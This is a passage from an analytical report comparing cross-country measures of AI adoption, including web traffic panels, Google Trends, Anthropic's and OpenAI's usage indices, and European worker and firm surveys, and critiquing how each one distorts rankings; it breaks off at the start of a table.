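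Visits per person are better to compare with readiness scores than visits relative to GDP, which are harder to interpret because they equal visits per person divided by income per person. If AI use rises less than proportionally with income, dividing by GDP automatically makes poor countries look like high performers. For example, if the income elasticity of AI use is 0.7, a country that is ten times richer has about five times the use per person but only half the use per dollar of GDP.

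Liu and Wang compared generative AI traffic with GDP when they described adoption in middle-income economies as disproportionately high. India had 14% of America's GDP and more than half of America's generative AI traffic, while the Philippines had 1.4% of America's GDP and nearly 20% of its traffic. India's figure mostly reflects a population more than four times the size of America's. The Philippines was a better example because it also ranked 18th in the world in visits per internet user, which Liu and Wang attributed to its outsourcing industry. By April 2025, it had dropped out of the top 30.

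Dividing by internet users instead of the whole population shows only whether people use AI once they are online. It favours countries where few people are connected, and it removes the effect of internet access, which is part of what a readiness index is supposed to capture and is among the AIPI's indicators. A test of the whole index should therefore divide by total or working-age population.

Google visits are another benchmark, since they reflect general web use. In April 2025, the United States made 21.5% of the world's visits to Google and 17.0% of those to ChatGPT. The shares were 6.5% and 2.6% for Japan, 4.9% and 8.2% for India, and 1.9% and 2.5% for South Korea. So Americans and Japanese people use ChatGPT less than their general web use would suggest, and poor infrastructure is unlikely to explain the gap.

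### The OECD's measure

*How people are using GenAI chatbots*, published by the OECD's AI policy site, estimates usage by dividing the number of people who visit ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini in a month, counting each person once, by total population. It covers 37 members of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group that does not include China or the United Arab Emirates. On average, usage rose from about 18% of the population in January 2025 to 28% in January 2026. It more than doubled in Japan and Türkiye. Singapore led throughout, rising from 36% to 63%, and the Netherlands was near or above 50%.

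The OECD team found that its figures correlated across countries at 0.63 with Eurostat's household survey and at 0.78 (an R² of about 0.61) with Microsoft's estimates. Singapore is far ahead in both the OECD and Microsoft figures, which probably raises the second correlation. The sources agree closely enough to separate high-use countries from low-use ones, but not to settle whether a country ranks 15th or 25th.

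Average usage was 27% on the OECD's measure in the last quarter of 2025, 30% on Microsoft's and just under 33% on Eurostat's. The OECD team attributes its lower figure mainly to differences in definition. Eurostat counts anyone who has used generative AI in the past three months, and some respondents may include the AI summaries in Google's results. The OECD measure averages monthly figures, so occasional users count for less.

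The denominators matter more in the comparison with Microsoft, because the OECD divides by the whole population and Microsoft by people aged 15 to 64. Only about 8% of people aged 65 and over used the chatbots in early 2026, against more than half of those aged 25 to 34. If 65% of the population is aged 15 to 64 and 20% is older, usage by 27% of everyone means nearly 40% of the working-age group. On the same basis, Similarweb's estimate is well above Microsoft's, even though it leaves out apps. In Singapore, the OECD's figure is higher even without this adjustment, at 63% of all residents against Microsoft's 60.9% of working-age people for the second half of 2025. One person with a phone and a laptop may count as two visitors, a problem that Liu and Wang acknowledge in Semrush's data.

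Dividing by total population also lowers the measured usage rate of countries with older populations. Suppose that in each of two countries, 50% of people under 65 and 8% of people over 65 use a chatbot. If 7% of a country's people are over 65, its usage rate is 47%. If 30% are, as is roughly the case in Japan, the rate is 37%.

Similarweb and Semrush agree less about how long visits last. The OECD found that the average visit in its countries lasted about 4.5 minutes in mid-2024 and just over 5.5 minutes in early 2026. Semrush's average for ChatGPT rose from 7 to 15 minutes between April 2024 and April 2025. The two samples cover different countries and sites, but that seems unlikely to explain a near-threefold difference. The firms may use different rules for when a visit ends if someone leaves a browser tab open. Visit length is therefore a poor measure of how intensively people use AI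 for now.

### What a search score means

Google Trends reports how often people search for a term. It is free, up to date and available for most countries, so researchers sometimes use it where they have no usage data. Google takes a sample of searches and divides the number of searches for a term by the total number in the same place and period. It then scales the results so that the highest is 100.

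Google Trends scores each country by the share of its searches that are for a given term, relative to the country with the highest share. If 10,000 of one country's 2 million monthly searches are for ChatGPT (0.5%), and 1 million of another's 500 million are (0.2%), the first country scores 100 and the second 40, although the second has 100 times as many searches for ChatGPT. Adding a third country with a share of 1% lowers their scores to 50 and 20. The scores therefore do not measure how many people searched for ChatGPT, let alone how many use it. Terms that few people search for appear as 0, which affects small countries most. Google also warns that Trends is not a scientific poll, and the data include some automated searches.

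Language affects the scores too. A search for the English term "artificial intelligence" misses people who type "inteligencia artificial". Google recommends using its "topics", which combine names, spellings and languages. Brand names such as ChatGPT vary less between languages, though some people write them in Korean or Arabic script.

A more serious problem is that people who already use a chatbot have little reason to search for it, since they can type the address, open a bookmark or tap an app. Suppose that 40% of people in one country use ChatGPT and one in ten of them reaches it through Google, while in another country 10% use it and half of them search for it first. The first country has 4 searchers per 100 people and the second has 5, so the second scores higher on search interest even though its share of users is a quarter as large. Search interest may even fall as use becomes routine.

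This may be why search data rank countries differently from traffic data. *From Search to GenAI Queries* (2026), a study of how people look for information about physics, compared search interest in ChatGPT within Google's Science category in India, Brazil, Argentina, the United States and the United Kingdom. The United States and the United Kingdom averaged 23.7 and 19.6, substantially lower than the other three, but the United States is well ahead of India in Semrush's figures for visits per internet user. In all five countries, search interest dropped during academic holidays and recovered with the new term, so students probably accounted for much of it.

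The same effect could explain why Sri Lanka has high search interest but a low usage estimate from Microsoft, if many Sri Lankans were discovering ChatGPT and few were using it regularly.

Liu and Wang checked Semrush's data against Google Trends and found that worldwide visits to ChatGPT rose, levelled off and dipped at holidays in step with worldwide searches. This supports Semrush's global trend up to March 2024, but it doesn't test Semrush's ranking of countries.

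### Search interest beside a readiness index

Santonen and Kaivo-oja (2024), in *Global Interest in Artificial Intelligence*, compared search interest with a readiness index. They collected Google Trends scores from 2004 to February 2024 for 17 terms, including "machine learning", "speech recognition", "tokenization" and "pose estimation". They averaged each country's rank across the terms, then calculated rank correlations between these averages and the 39 indicators of the 2023 Government AI Readiness Index.

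Only 80 of the 250 countries and territories in Google Trends had a score above zero for any term. The top 30 included Singapore, South Korea, China and the United States, as readiness indices would suggest, but also Ethiopia, Nepal, Nigeria, Kenya, Pakistan, Bangladesh and Sri Lanka, which usually rank low on those indices. Santonen and Kaivo-oja take this as a sign of growing interest in less developed countries. Scaling may also explain it, because Google Trends scores are based on a term's share of all searches in a country. Technical terms will make up a larger share where relatively few people are online and many of them are students than where everyone is online and also searches for everyday topics.

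Eleven of the 39 indicators correlated with search interest, none of them strongly. The highest correlations were 0.47 for the number of AI research papers, 0.37 for the quality of engineering and technology education, 0.37 for the number of start-ups outside AI worth over a billion dollars, and 0.36 for the availability of venture capital. Broadband quality, household internet access and having an AI strategy had no significant correlation. With 39 tests at the usual 5% threshold, about two would appear significant by chance, so the weakest of the eleven deserve little confidence.

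The correlation with GDP was also weak, at 0.29 or 0.37 depending on how Santonen and Kaivo-oja combined the terms. They appear to have used total GDP, which partly measures a country's size, though they describe richer countries as more interested. Google reports a zero for rarely used terms, and the study put any country without data for a term in last place. A small rich country could therefore rank low because too few of its residents searched for "entity recognition" to register. This would explain why the correlation with GDP was strongest for specialised terms (0.66 for "pose estimation") and absent for "artificial intelligence".

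Santonen and Kaivo-oja conclude that responsive governments, ethical principles and a mature technology sector encourage public adoption of AI. Their data can't support a causal claim and contain little information about adoption. The 17 search terms are the vocabulary of people who study or build AI, which is probably why research papers and engineering education correlated best. People who use ChatGPT for everyday tasks such as drafting letters have no reason to search for these terms.

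## Usage recorded by AI companies

Every conversation with Claude or ChatGPT passes through Anthropic's or OpenAI's own systems, so the companies can measure usage without a panel. Both now publish usage figures by country. These figures are more direct than Microsoft's or Semrush's, but each company's figures cover only its own customers, and a country can rank high on one product and low on another.

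### Claude use per working-age person

Anthropic's measure, the Anthropic AI Usage Index (AUI), is a ratio of two shares:

AUI = country's share of Claude use ÷ country's share of the working-age population

*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) introduced the AUI, which divides a country's share of Claude usage by its share of the working-age population. The report used a million conversations from one week in August 2025 on Claude.ai, the consumer website. The United States had 21.6% of the conversations and an AUI of 3.62, which implies about 6% of the working-age population. India had 7.2% and an AUI of 0.27, which implies about 27%.

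Both population shares are too high to be shares of the whole world's working-age population. India has a little under a fifth of the world's working-age people and the United States about 4%. The shares therefore seem to be based on only about 3.7 billion people, probably because Anthropic leaves out China and other places where it doesn't offer Claude. An AUI of 1 means average use among the remaining countries. Adding China's population would raise every other country's AUI by the same proportion and leave their ranking unchanged.

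The AUI measures only relative use. If Claude use rises by 50% in Brazil and doubles everywhere else, Brazil's AUI falls by about a quarter. The index also combines how many people use Claude with how much each person uses it, because Anthropic samples conversations, not people. Someone who starts ten conversations in a week adds as much to the index as ten people who start one each.

Israel had the highest AUI in August 2025, at 7, followed by Singapore (4.57), Australia (4.10), New Zealand (4.05) and South Korea (3.73). The United States was sixth, ahead of Canada (2.91), the United Kingdom (2.67), France (1.94), Japan (1.86) and Germany (1.84). Indonesia was at 0.36 and Nigeria at 0.2.

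The United States ranks sixth on the AUI, which is much closer to its position on readiness indices than its 21st place in Microsoft's estimates or 25th in Semrush's. But France has about half the American AUI and a far higher share of AI users in Microsoft's data. Denmark's AUI was only 2.1 in November 2025, although ChatGPT reaches a much larger share of Danes than of Americans in Semrush's estimates. Americans may be more likely to choose Claude over ChatGPT, or Claude's American users may use it more often. Appel and colleagues suggest that countries with closer links to Silicon Valley may know more about Claude. The AUI can't separate a country's demand for AI from Claude's share of its market.

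Some countries' usage tiers fit neither their income nor their readiness well. Kuwait is in the lowest of the four tiers with measurable use, alongside Ghana, Mongolia and Rwanda. Rwanda is one of the World Bank's AIPI overperformers, but a country that poor would be expected to use Claude very little, so its low AUI doesn't prove that its policies failed.

Appel and colleagues found that, across countries, 1% higher GDP per working-age person was associated with about 0.7% more Claude use. They suggest that digital infrastructure, the mix of jobs, regulation, awareness of Claude, and trust in AI may explain differences between countries, but they did not test which of these matter.

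Differences among American states suggest that the mix of jobs may affect AI usage. *Economic primitives* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that the share of workers in computer and mathematical occupations accounts for nearly two thirds of the variation in AUI among the states. In the August data, income accounted for less than half. States differ less in income than countries do, and they share national laws and mostly the same language, so the mix of jobs can account for more of the variation in usage. The same may be true among rich countries.

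Anthropic found that differences in use between countries changed little from August to November 2025, with no sign that low-use countries were catching up. In February 2026, the distribution became slightly more unequal. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that the 20 countries with the highest use per person accounted for 48% of population-adjusted use, up from 45%. Use in American states was still converging, but more slowly than before.

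In June, Anthropic (2026) replaced its week-long samples with continuous daily sampling and linked the usage records of about 9,700 people to their survey answers. The main report gives no new AUI ranking. People in high-income countries estimated that AI could do a smaller share of their tasks than other respondents did, by about 10 percentage points. All respondents were Claude users, so their answers don't represent national opinion.

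### The dispute over income

*Economic primitives* described differences between countries as "well-explained by GDP per capita". Strauss (2026) challenged this in *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?*, using Anthropic's public data. He divided 114 countries into three equal groups by income and estimated a separate elasticity for each group.

| Countries | Elasticity of Claude use with respect to income |
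|---|---|
| Low income | 0.76 |
| Middle income | 0.44 |
| High income | 0.63 |
| All together | 0.69 |

Strauss's essay on the same analysis, *What does Anthropic's Latest Economic Index Data Really tell us?* (2026), singles out the Seychelles, whose index was many times higher than that of any comparable country. He thinks the likely reason is that people elsewhere routed their traffic through VPNs or proxy servers there. Without the Seychelles, income accounts for only about 17% of the variation in the index among middle-income countries.

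Strauss writes that Anthropic should have removed the Seychelles. According to a footnote in *Economic primitives*, Anthropic did exclude it from all geographic analyses, because much of its traffic on the sampling dates was abusive. It evidently stayed in the data Anthropic released, so other researchers need to remove it themselves. Strauss calculates that dropping the outliers changes the overall elasticity by only about 5%.

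In very small countries, a few conversations can change the AUI substantially. The Seychelles, with roughly 80,000 working-age people, would need only about 20 of the million sampled conversations to reach an AUI of 1. Anthropic's regressions include only countries with at least 200 conversations, so a country that small is included only if its AUI is about 9 or more. This threshold excludes small, poor countries where few people use Claude but keeps those with unusually high use, which probably makes the link between income and use look a little weaker than it is.

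The figures for middle-income countries don't show that the link between income and AI usage disappears. With 37 countries and an R² of 17%, the usual 95% confidence interval around the elasticity of 0.44 runs from about 0.1 to 0.8, which includes Anthropic's estimate of 0.69. The group's narrower range of incomes, from $9,273 per working-age person in South Africa to $38,209 in Poland, also tends to lower R². Still, Strauss shows that income leaves most of the variation in usage within this group unexplained.

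He also concludes from a low elasticity that middle-income countries use AI more than their wealth predicts. But a low elasticity only means that use rises slowly with income within the group, and the group as a whole could still be above or below the global line. His claim that much of the world's population lives in these countries is also doubtful, because India and Indonesia fall in his low-income group and China isn't in the data.

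Strauss's point about precision is stronger. Anthropic's interval for the overall elasticity is 0.61 to 0.77. Strauss also estimated the elasticity with partial pooling, which lets each group have its own value but pulls the values towards a common average, and got an interval of 0.33 to 0.74. Saying that Claude use rises less than proportionally with income is therefore safer than relying on 0.7 for a particular country.

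Strauss was also wary of Anthropic's finding that the gap between countries was stable. He calculated that the median high-income country's use grew by 26% between August and November 2025, compared with 14% for middle-income and 22% for low-income countries. Anthropic's finding in February that use had become slightly more concentrated is consistent with faster growth in high-income countries.

### ChatGPT messages per person

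ChatGPT has many more users than Claude, so OpenAI's records should better reflect AI use in general. OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, updated in October 2026 with figures to September, ranks countries by ChatGPT messages per person. It covers the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, which individuals usually manage for themselves.

According to OpenAI (2026), the Dominican Republic and Haiti each rose nine places in the ranking in the first quarter of 2026, and Japan rose eight.

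| Country | Rank, last quarter of 2025 | Rank, first quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | 15 | 11 |
| Costa Rica | 38 | 33 |
| Japan | 43 | 35 |
| Brazil | 47 | 42 |
| Dominican Republic | 53 | 44 |
| Mexico | 60 | 54 |
| Haiti | 91 | 82 |

In the second quarter, Peru, Uruguay and Costa Rica gained the most places among 144 countries. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) presents this as evidence that the gap between early and late adopters is closing, but ranks alone can't show that. A country in 50th place with 1.00 messages per person would gain nine places by rising to 1.06 if the nine countries above it stayed between 1.01 and 1.05. If the leader went from 10 messages to 12 in the same quarter, the gap would still widen. OpenAI also reports that use grew faster in parts of Latin America, Oceania and Africa than elsewhere, which would narrow the ratio between countries. Without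 the number of messages per person, outsiders can't check by how much.

Japan ranked 35th for ChatGPT messages per person and 48th in Microsoft's estimates of the share of people who use AI in the same quarter. The two lists cover different countries, but the gap may mean that Japanese people who use ChatGPT use it a good deal.

OpenAI also publishes the share of messages that concern work. Rediff's *India's Use Of ChatGPT 4 Times Global Average* (2026) reported 35% for India and 30% for the world. The same article lists 75% of messages as unrelated to work, which contradicts the 35% unless the two figures cover different groups. Its headline is also easy to misread as saying that the average Indian uses ChatGPT more than the average person elsewhere. The detailed comparisons instead concern types of question, with coding questions at nearly three times the global median and education questions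 at nearly twice. Semrush's figures for visits per person suggest that the average Indian uses it less.

The share of use that is for work also depends on the product. Anthropic classified 46% of Claude.ai conversations in November 2025 as work, 19% as coursework and 35% as personal use. Coursework's share was highest in the countries with the lowest GDP per head, while personal use was more common in rich countries. By February 2026, personal use had risen to 42% and coursework had fallen to 12%, partly because students in some countries were on holiday. The share of a country's AI use that is for work can therefore fall because personal use has grown, even if nobody uses AI less for work.

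### Where people use the most capable tools

OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) compares countries' advanced use of AI. OpenAI defines the capability overhang as the gap between what AI tools can do and what typical users do with them.

OpenAI measures depth of use mainly by reasoning tokens, the units of text a model produces while working through a problem before it answers. Among subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, which costs $20 a month, someone at the 95th percentile uses seven times as many as the median user. In OpenAI's comparison of the more than 70 countries with the most ChatGPT users, the leading countries used three times as many reasoning tokens per subscriber as the lagging ones, and Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam had the highest averages. Vietnam and Pakistan also repeatedly ranked near the top in use of agentic tools, including Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Singapore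 and the Netherlands had the largest shares of their populations using ChatGPT.

These comparisons between countries cover only Plus subscribers. A subscription costs $240 a year, about 0.3% of GDP per head in the United States and roughly 15% in Pakistan. A Pakistani who pays for one is more likely to be a software developer with foreign clients than someone who wants help with letters. OpenAI acknowledges that subscribers in poorer countries may be heavier users than the average resident. Sharing a subscription to save money would also raise average use per subscription.

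Usage per subscriber and usage per adult can rank countries differently. In an invented example, country P has 100 million adults and 50,000 subscribers, who each give an agent 30 tasks a month. Country Q has 10 million adults and 500,000 subscribers, who each give an agent 10 tasks a month. P's usage per subscriber is three times Q's, but P has 15 agent tasks a month per 1,000 adults, compared with 500 in Q.

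OpenAI's *How countries can end the capability overhang*, which announced the report, claims that some countries are solving harder problems with AI "regardless of how many resources they have". The data support this for subscribers in Vietnam and Pakistan, but not for either country as a whole. OpenAI's *How India uses ChatGPT* claims only that paying users in India have closed much of the gap. One of the report's comparisons does include free accounts, and it shows that users in Singapore each send more than three times as many coding messages as users in a typical country. A rich country therefore leads on at least one kind of advanced use when free users are counted.

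Claude use follows a similar pattern among the few users in poorer countries. Coding made up more than half of Claude use in India in August 2025, compared with about a third worldwide. Requests for help building mobile apps were 1.85 times as common in Vietnam as worldwide. Anthropic suggests that the first people to use AI in a poor country are mostly technical users and students, and that everyday uses follow as more people join. Adoption is further along in richer countries, so the average user there does simpler things.

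People in countries with low Claude use are also more likely to hand over a whole task rather than work through it with Claude. Appel and colleagues found this even after adjusting for each country's mix of tasks. According to Anthropic's shorter summary, 1% more use goes with roughly 3% less automation. That can't be right, because a country with twice the use of another would then have about an eighth of its automation. The regression coefficient is −3.1, which more likely means that the share of automated conversations falls by about three percentage points when the AUI rises by one.

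Even basic use can involve delegating a task. Asking for a translation in one message, for example, counts as automation but leaves the model almost nothing to decide. Anthropic therefore separately measures how much freedom users give Claude to make decisions, and finds that this is also greater in countries with low use.

Reasoning tokens are also a poor measure of benefit. heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* criticises OpenAI for treating heavier use of reasoning as if it made people more productive, and points out that OpenAI gains most from more use. The company also sells to governments through its OpenAI for Countries programme, which 11 countries had joined by January 2026. Like Microsoft, it has a commercial reason to tell governments that they are behind.

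Advanced tools have therefore reached skilled workers in countries where most people don't use AI at all. Advanced use per resident remains unknown, because the companies' country rankings leave out their coding agents (Codex in *Signals* and Claude Code in the AUI). This gap is growing because coding is moving from Claude.ai to Claude Code. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the share of computer and mathematical tasks fell by 18% on Claude.ai and rose by 14% in the traffic that includes Claude Code. If a country's developers switch to Claude Code, its AUI could fall while its advanced use rises.

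### Which occupations use Claude

In the IMF working paper *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, Fan and Nguyen (2026) use Anthropic's data to study who benefits from Claude within each country. Anthropic matches each conversation to a task typical of some occupation and uses Claude to estimate how much time the conversation saved. Fan and Nguyen group the tasks into nine broad occupations, rank these by pay in each country, and compare where the time savings fall with where people work. Their AI concentration index is 0 if the savings favour neither high-paid nor low-paid occupations, and close to 1 if nearly all of them go to a small, well-paid group.

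In February 2026, the index was 0.49 in the United States, 0.78 in Kenya, 0.84 in India and 0.98 in Tanzania. In the United States, professionals such as engineers, teachers and lawyers made up 23% of workers and accounted for 84% of the time saved. In India, managers and professionals made up less than 10% of workers and accounted for nearly all of the time saved.

Much of the difference between the American and Tanzanian figures comes from the mix of jobs in each country, so the lower American figure doesn't necessarily mean that AI use is spread widely across the workforce. If American professionals received every hour saved, Fan and Nguyen's formula would give the United States an index of about 0.53, slightly above the actual 0.49. Professionals make up less than 5% of workers in Tanzania, so the same pattern of use there gives a figure close to 1. The index shows that fewer Tanzanians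 have the kind of job in which people use Claude, but it is much weaker evidence of whether Tanzanian clerks or shop workers are slower to use AI than American ones.

Anthropic's privacy rules also make use in small samples look narrower than it is. The company withholds any combination of country and task with fewer than 15 conversations or fewer than five accounts. In a country with 300 sampled conversations, a task must account for at least 5% of them to appear, so software debugging may be listed while lesson planning, sales letters and nursing questions are not. About 29% of the conversations from the 117 countries with task data have no task label, mostly for this reason. Fan and Nguyen assume that the unlabelled conversations resemble the labelled ones. In 20 of the 81 countries they followed over three samples, every labelled conversation belonged to a single occupational group and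 the index never changed.

The concentration index fell in 23 of the 81 countries between August and November 2025, and in 43 between November and February. Fan and Nguyen suggest that use may be spreading to lower-paid work, but they acknowledge that Claude's customer base may simply be becoming more varied. The move of coding to Claude Code would also lower the index, because their country data exclude Claude Code.

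Fan and Nguyen estimate that the time saved by AI is worth 4.2% of GDP in high-income countries, 0.6% in middle-income countries and 0.1% in low-income ones. They scale up from Claude usage to all AI tools by assuming that Claude has a quarter of the market and applying the same multiplier to every country. This understates the savings in countries where people mostly use ChatGPT, so part of the estimated gap between rich and poor countries comes from differences in Claude's popularity.

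### What the companies' records leave out

| Source | What it compares | Accounts covered | Form of the country results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's AUI | Conversations per working-age person | Consumer plans on Claude.ai | Ratio to the average |
| OpenAI's *Signals* | Messages per person | Free, Go, Plus and Pro | Ranks |
| OpenAI's capability-overhang report | Reasoning tokens and tool use per user | Mostly Plus | Multiples of a typical country |

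Anthropic and OpenAI have no usage data for countries they don't serve, including China. Elsewhere, the use of local tools and rival chatbots lowers a country's figure just as a lack of interest in AI does. Comparing Claude and ChatGPT rankings would help distinguish these causes, because a country that ranks low on both is more likely to have low use overall.

Use through employers and schools is also missing, and it may be large in the countries with the highest readiness scores. According to OpenAI, every secondary school in Estonia has ChatGPT Edu, and more than 60% of the country's teachers use it weekly. Schools manage those accounts, so this use doesn't count towards Estonia's position in *Signals*. The AUI covers only Claude.ai, where 46% of use is for work, and leaves out Anthropic's programming interface, where 74% is. Like the web traffic data, the AUI therefore understates use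 in countries whose companies build AI into their own systems.

OpenAI clearly has figures that would be more useful than ranks. According to its capability-overhang report, nearly one in five Argentines use ChatGPT weekly, and Ireland has more than a million weekly users, at least 18% of its population. If Ireland's share is close to 18%, Argentina has about the same rate of use as a much richer country. OpenAI gives such figures only for some of its partner countries, and in different forms, so nobody can build a table from them.

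In the New Delhi commitments of 2026, AI companies agreed to publish statistics on how people use their products. The most useful statistics for comparing countries of similar income would be active users and messages per working-age person, with company and school accounts included and a user defined the same way at every company.

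## What people and firms report in surveys

Until AI companies publish statistics of that kind, surveys are the only way to count use across every product, device and employer's account. Someone who uses Gemini on a phone, ChatGPT at college and Copilot in a part-time job can report all three in one answer. But the answer depends on how people understand the question and what they remember. The best surveys for comparing countries come from Eurostat, the EU's statistics agency, because national statistics offices collect the data under common rules. These surveys don't cover the United States, so American figures come from other questionnaires.

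### Individuals in Europe

Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* (2026) reports that 33% of people aged 16 to 74 in the EU said in 2025 that they had used a generative AI tool in the previous three months. The 2025 survey was the first to ask about AI, and most countries ran it in the second quarter. Within the EU, the share was highest in Denmark at 48%, followed by Estonia and Malta at 47% and Finland at 46%, and lowest in Romania at 18%, Italy at 20% and Bulgaria at 23%. Outside the EU, it was 56% in Norway and 47% in Switzerland, and Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus among EU leaders in GenAI use* (2025) gives 18.6% for Serbia and 17.2% for Turkey.

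The Nordic countries in these results use AI about as much as one would expect from their high AIPI scores. Denmark, which Microsoft's researchers named as an underperformer, leads the EU. Income is a weaker guide to usage. Greece, at about 44%, has more than twice Italy's share of users, although Italy is considerably richer.

AI use varies more by age than by any other characteristic Eurostat reports. Among people aged 16 to 24, 64% were users, compared with 7% of those aged 65 to 74. A national figure therefore depends on the survey's upper age limit. Eurostat's 46% for Finland covers people up to 74, while the Finnish statistics office, which interviews people up to 89, reported 41% for the same year. The office's figure rose to 58% in 2026, with 85% among those aged 16 to 24, according to Tilastokeskus' *Tekoälyn käyttö yleistynyt nopeasti* (2026). If use grew at a similar rate in other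 countries, Eurostat's 2025 table is already a poor guide to current levels, and perhaps to how countries rank.

Use for work is less common, at 15% of people in the EU. Euronews (2026) lists Norway at 35.4%, Switzerland at 34.4%, Denmark at 27.2%, Finland at 25.1% and Hungary last at 1.3%. Microsoft placed Hungary ahead of the United States in 2025, which would mean that more than a quarter of working-age Hungarians used AI. It is unlikely that almost none of them used it for work, so a problem with the question or the data in Hungary seems the better explanation for the low figure.

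### Firms

Eurostat's enterprise survey covers firms with at least ten employees and leaves out agriculture, mining and finance. A firm counts as an AI user if it has at least one technology from a list. *AI technologies* (2025), from the Dutch statistics office CBS, lists the seven that Eurostat asked about: machine learning, text mining, speech recognition, image recognition, software that generates language, software that automates workflows or helps with decisions, and machines that move on their own, such as service robots.

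A warehouse with one self-driving vehicle therefore counts, but a law firm whose staff paste letters into a free chatbot may not, because the person filling in the form may not know about it or may not think of it as something the firm does. The list also changes. Luxtoday's *20% of EU companies already use artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that the 2025 survey added a question about generating images, video and sound, which 9.5% of firms did. Some of the rise since 2024 may come from firms that do nothing else on the list.

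By those definitions, 20% of EU firms used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% in 2024 and 8.1% in 2023. Denmark (42%), Finland (37.8%) and Sweden (35%) had the highest shares, according to The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. Romania (5.2%), Poland (8.4%) and Bulgaria (8.5%) had the lowest.

Several national offices have since published results for 2026. The Danish figures appear in B.T.'s *Danske virksomheder bruger i stigende grad kunstig intelligens* (2026), the Finnish in Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026), the German in Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), and the Latvian in Centrālā statistikas pārvalde's *Uzņēmumos pieaug mākslīgā intelekta izmantošana* (2026).

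| Country | Firms using AI, 2025 | Firms using AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 42% | 59% |
| Finland | 38% | 55% |
| Germany | 26% | 37% |
| Latvia | 12.2% | 18.5% |

The gap between Denmark and Latvia grew from about 30 points to 40, but the ratio between them fell slightly, from 3.4 to 3.2. Whether Latvia is falling behind depends on the measure, as with the gap Microsoft reports between the Global North and South.

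Much of Latvia's low average comes from its small firms. AI is used by 62.9% of large Latvian firms, 28.8% of medium-sized firms and 15.3% of small ones. The share for large firms is higher than the average for all Danish firms. *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (Colajanni, 2026) found that smaller firms lag in every European country it studied. Since the survey counts firms and not their employees, a country with many small firms will look less advanced than its workers' experience would suggest. The mix of industries has a similar effect. data.europa.eu's *Artificial intelligence in Europe* reports that more than 60% of EU firms in information and communication used AI in 2025, compared with generally less than 12% in construction, transport and hospitality.

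Telecompaper's *Over 4 in 10 European companies using AI* reports an October 2026 Eurobarometer survey (one of the European Commission's regular polls) in which 42% of small, medium-sized and mid-cap firms said they used AI or "algorithmic management", meaning software that allocates or monitors work. That is about twice Eurostat's 20%, even though the sample leaves out the largest firms, which use AI most. AI use grew rapidly in the year between the two surveys, so the wider definition probably explains only part of the difference.

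### Generative AI at work in 35 countries

Neither Eurostat survey explains why workers in one country use AI more than workers in similar jobs elsewhere. *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) tries to explain this using the 2024 European Working Conditions Survey. Interviewers met about 36,600 workers face to face in 35 countries (the 27 EU members, Norway, Switzerland and several countries that hope to join the EU). They asked whether people used AI at work that simplifies complex mental tasks or makes recommendations, with examples including ChatGPT and Midjourney.

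Across the 35 countries, 12% said yes. The share ranged from under 3% in Bosnia and Herzegovina to about a quarter in Luxembourg and was generally higher in northern and western Europe than in the south and east. Most interviews took place in the first half of 2024, so the study describes early users.

Occupation strongly predicted AI use. Henseke's index measures how much of each occupation's work language models could speed up. Language models rated the tasks in an OECD survey of adult skills, and each occupation's score is the share of its jobs that fall in the most exposed fifth. In the least exposed fifth of the workforce, 1.5% used AI, compared with nearly 25% in the most exposed fifth. AI use was 10.1 percentage points higher in occupations that scored one standard deviation higher on the index. The difference fell to 6.6 points after adjusting for education, seniority and computer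 use, and to 4.9 after also adjusting for industry and type of employment. These factors therefore account for about half of the original difference.

Skills affect how much people in exposed jobs use AI. Controlling for the other variables in the model, a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure raised use by 2.7 percentage points more among people with higher education than among those without it. The increase was also larger among people whose work involves solving problems and learning new things. Men were more likely to use AI than women (13.8% against 9.7%), and the gap was widest in the most exposed occupations, at 7.5 percentage points between men and women in the same occupation.

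The employer's role is less clear. Workplace size and training made no clear difference once the other factors were in the model, but each standard deviation increase in workers' say in decisions at work was associated with 1.6 points higher adoption. Henseke reads this as a sign that workers' own skills and influence drive adoption alongside company policy. Bick and colleagues, whose comparison of Europe and the United States Henseke discusses, consider employers' encouragement of AI use the most important factor. Henseke's result is only weak evidence against this, because the model has no measure of encouragement and firms that consult their staff may also be the firms that buy them tools.

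Countries still differed after all these adjustments. Henseke calculated how steeply AI use rises with exposure in each country. This slope correlated at 0.88 with the share of workers who use a computer almost all the time. Among countries with similar computer use, the slope was almost uncorrelated with GDP per worker (0.04), but it did correlate with the share of workers who receive training (0.49) and the amount of problem-solving in the average job (0.41). With 35 countries, the usual 95% interval around 0.49 runs from about 0.2 to 0.7. Henseke concludes that the differences within Europe reflect digital intensity, not wealth. This slightly overstates the result, because richer countries have more office jobs and more computers, and adjusting for computer use removes that part of income's effect.

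Henseke also checked the survey against Eurostat's enterprise data and found a correlation of 0.86 across 303 combinations of industry and country, which is good evidence that the same industries and countries rank high in both. In comparable firms, 13.8% of employees and 13.5% of firms used AI, but this close match is less meaningful because the share of employees using AI need not equal the share of firms using it.

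### Why 55% of Americans and 30% can both come out of the data

American surveys give far higher figures for AI use than Microsoft does. According to the Economics Observatory, a British website where economists explain research, a survey backed by the Federal Reserve found that 55% of American adults use AI tools. Microsoft estimated that about 30% of working-age Americans used AI around the start of 2026.

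Part of the gap may come from wording, since people asked about "AI tools" may count a phone's assistant or the summaries above their search results, while Microsoft counts visits to 19 listed sites and apps. Whether most euro area workers count as AI users also depends on how often they must use it. The European Central Bank (ECB) surveys about 20,000 people in 11 euro countries, and in The Brussels Times' *AI makes its way into the office* (2026) its economists put the share of workers who use AI at 52% in 2026. Business Quarter's *Euro area workplace AI adoption reaches 44%* (2026) reports a later ECB analysis in which 44% of employed people used AI at least weekly and about 18% used it daily.

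Estimates for European workers from around 2024 and 2025 show how much wording and samples can do together.

| Survey | Period | Whom it covers | What counts as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
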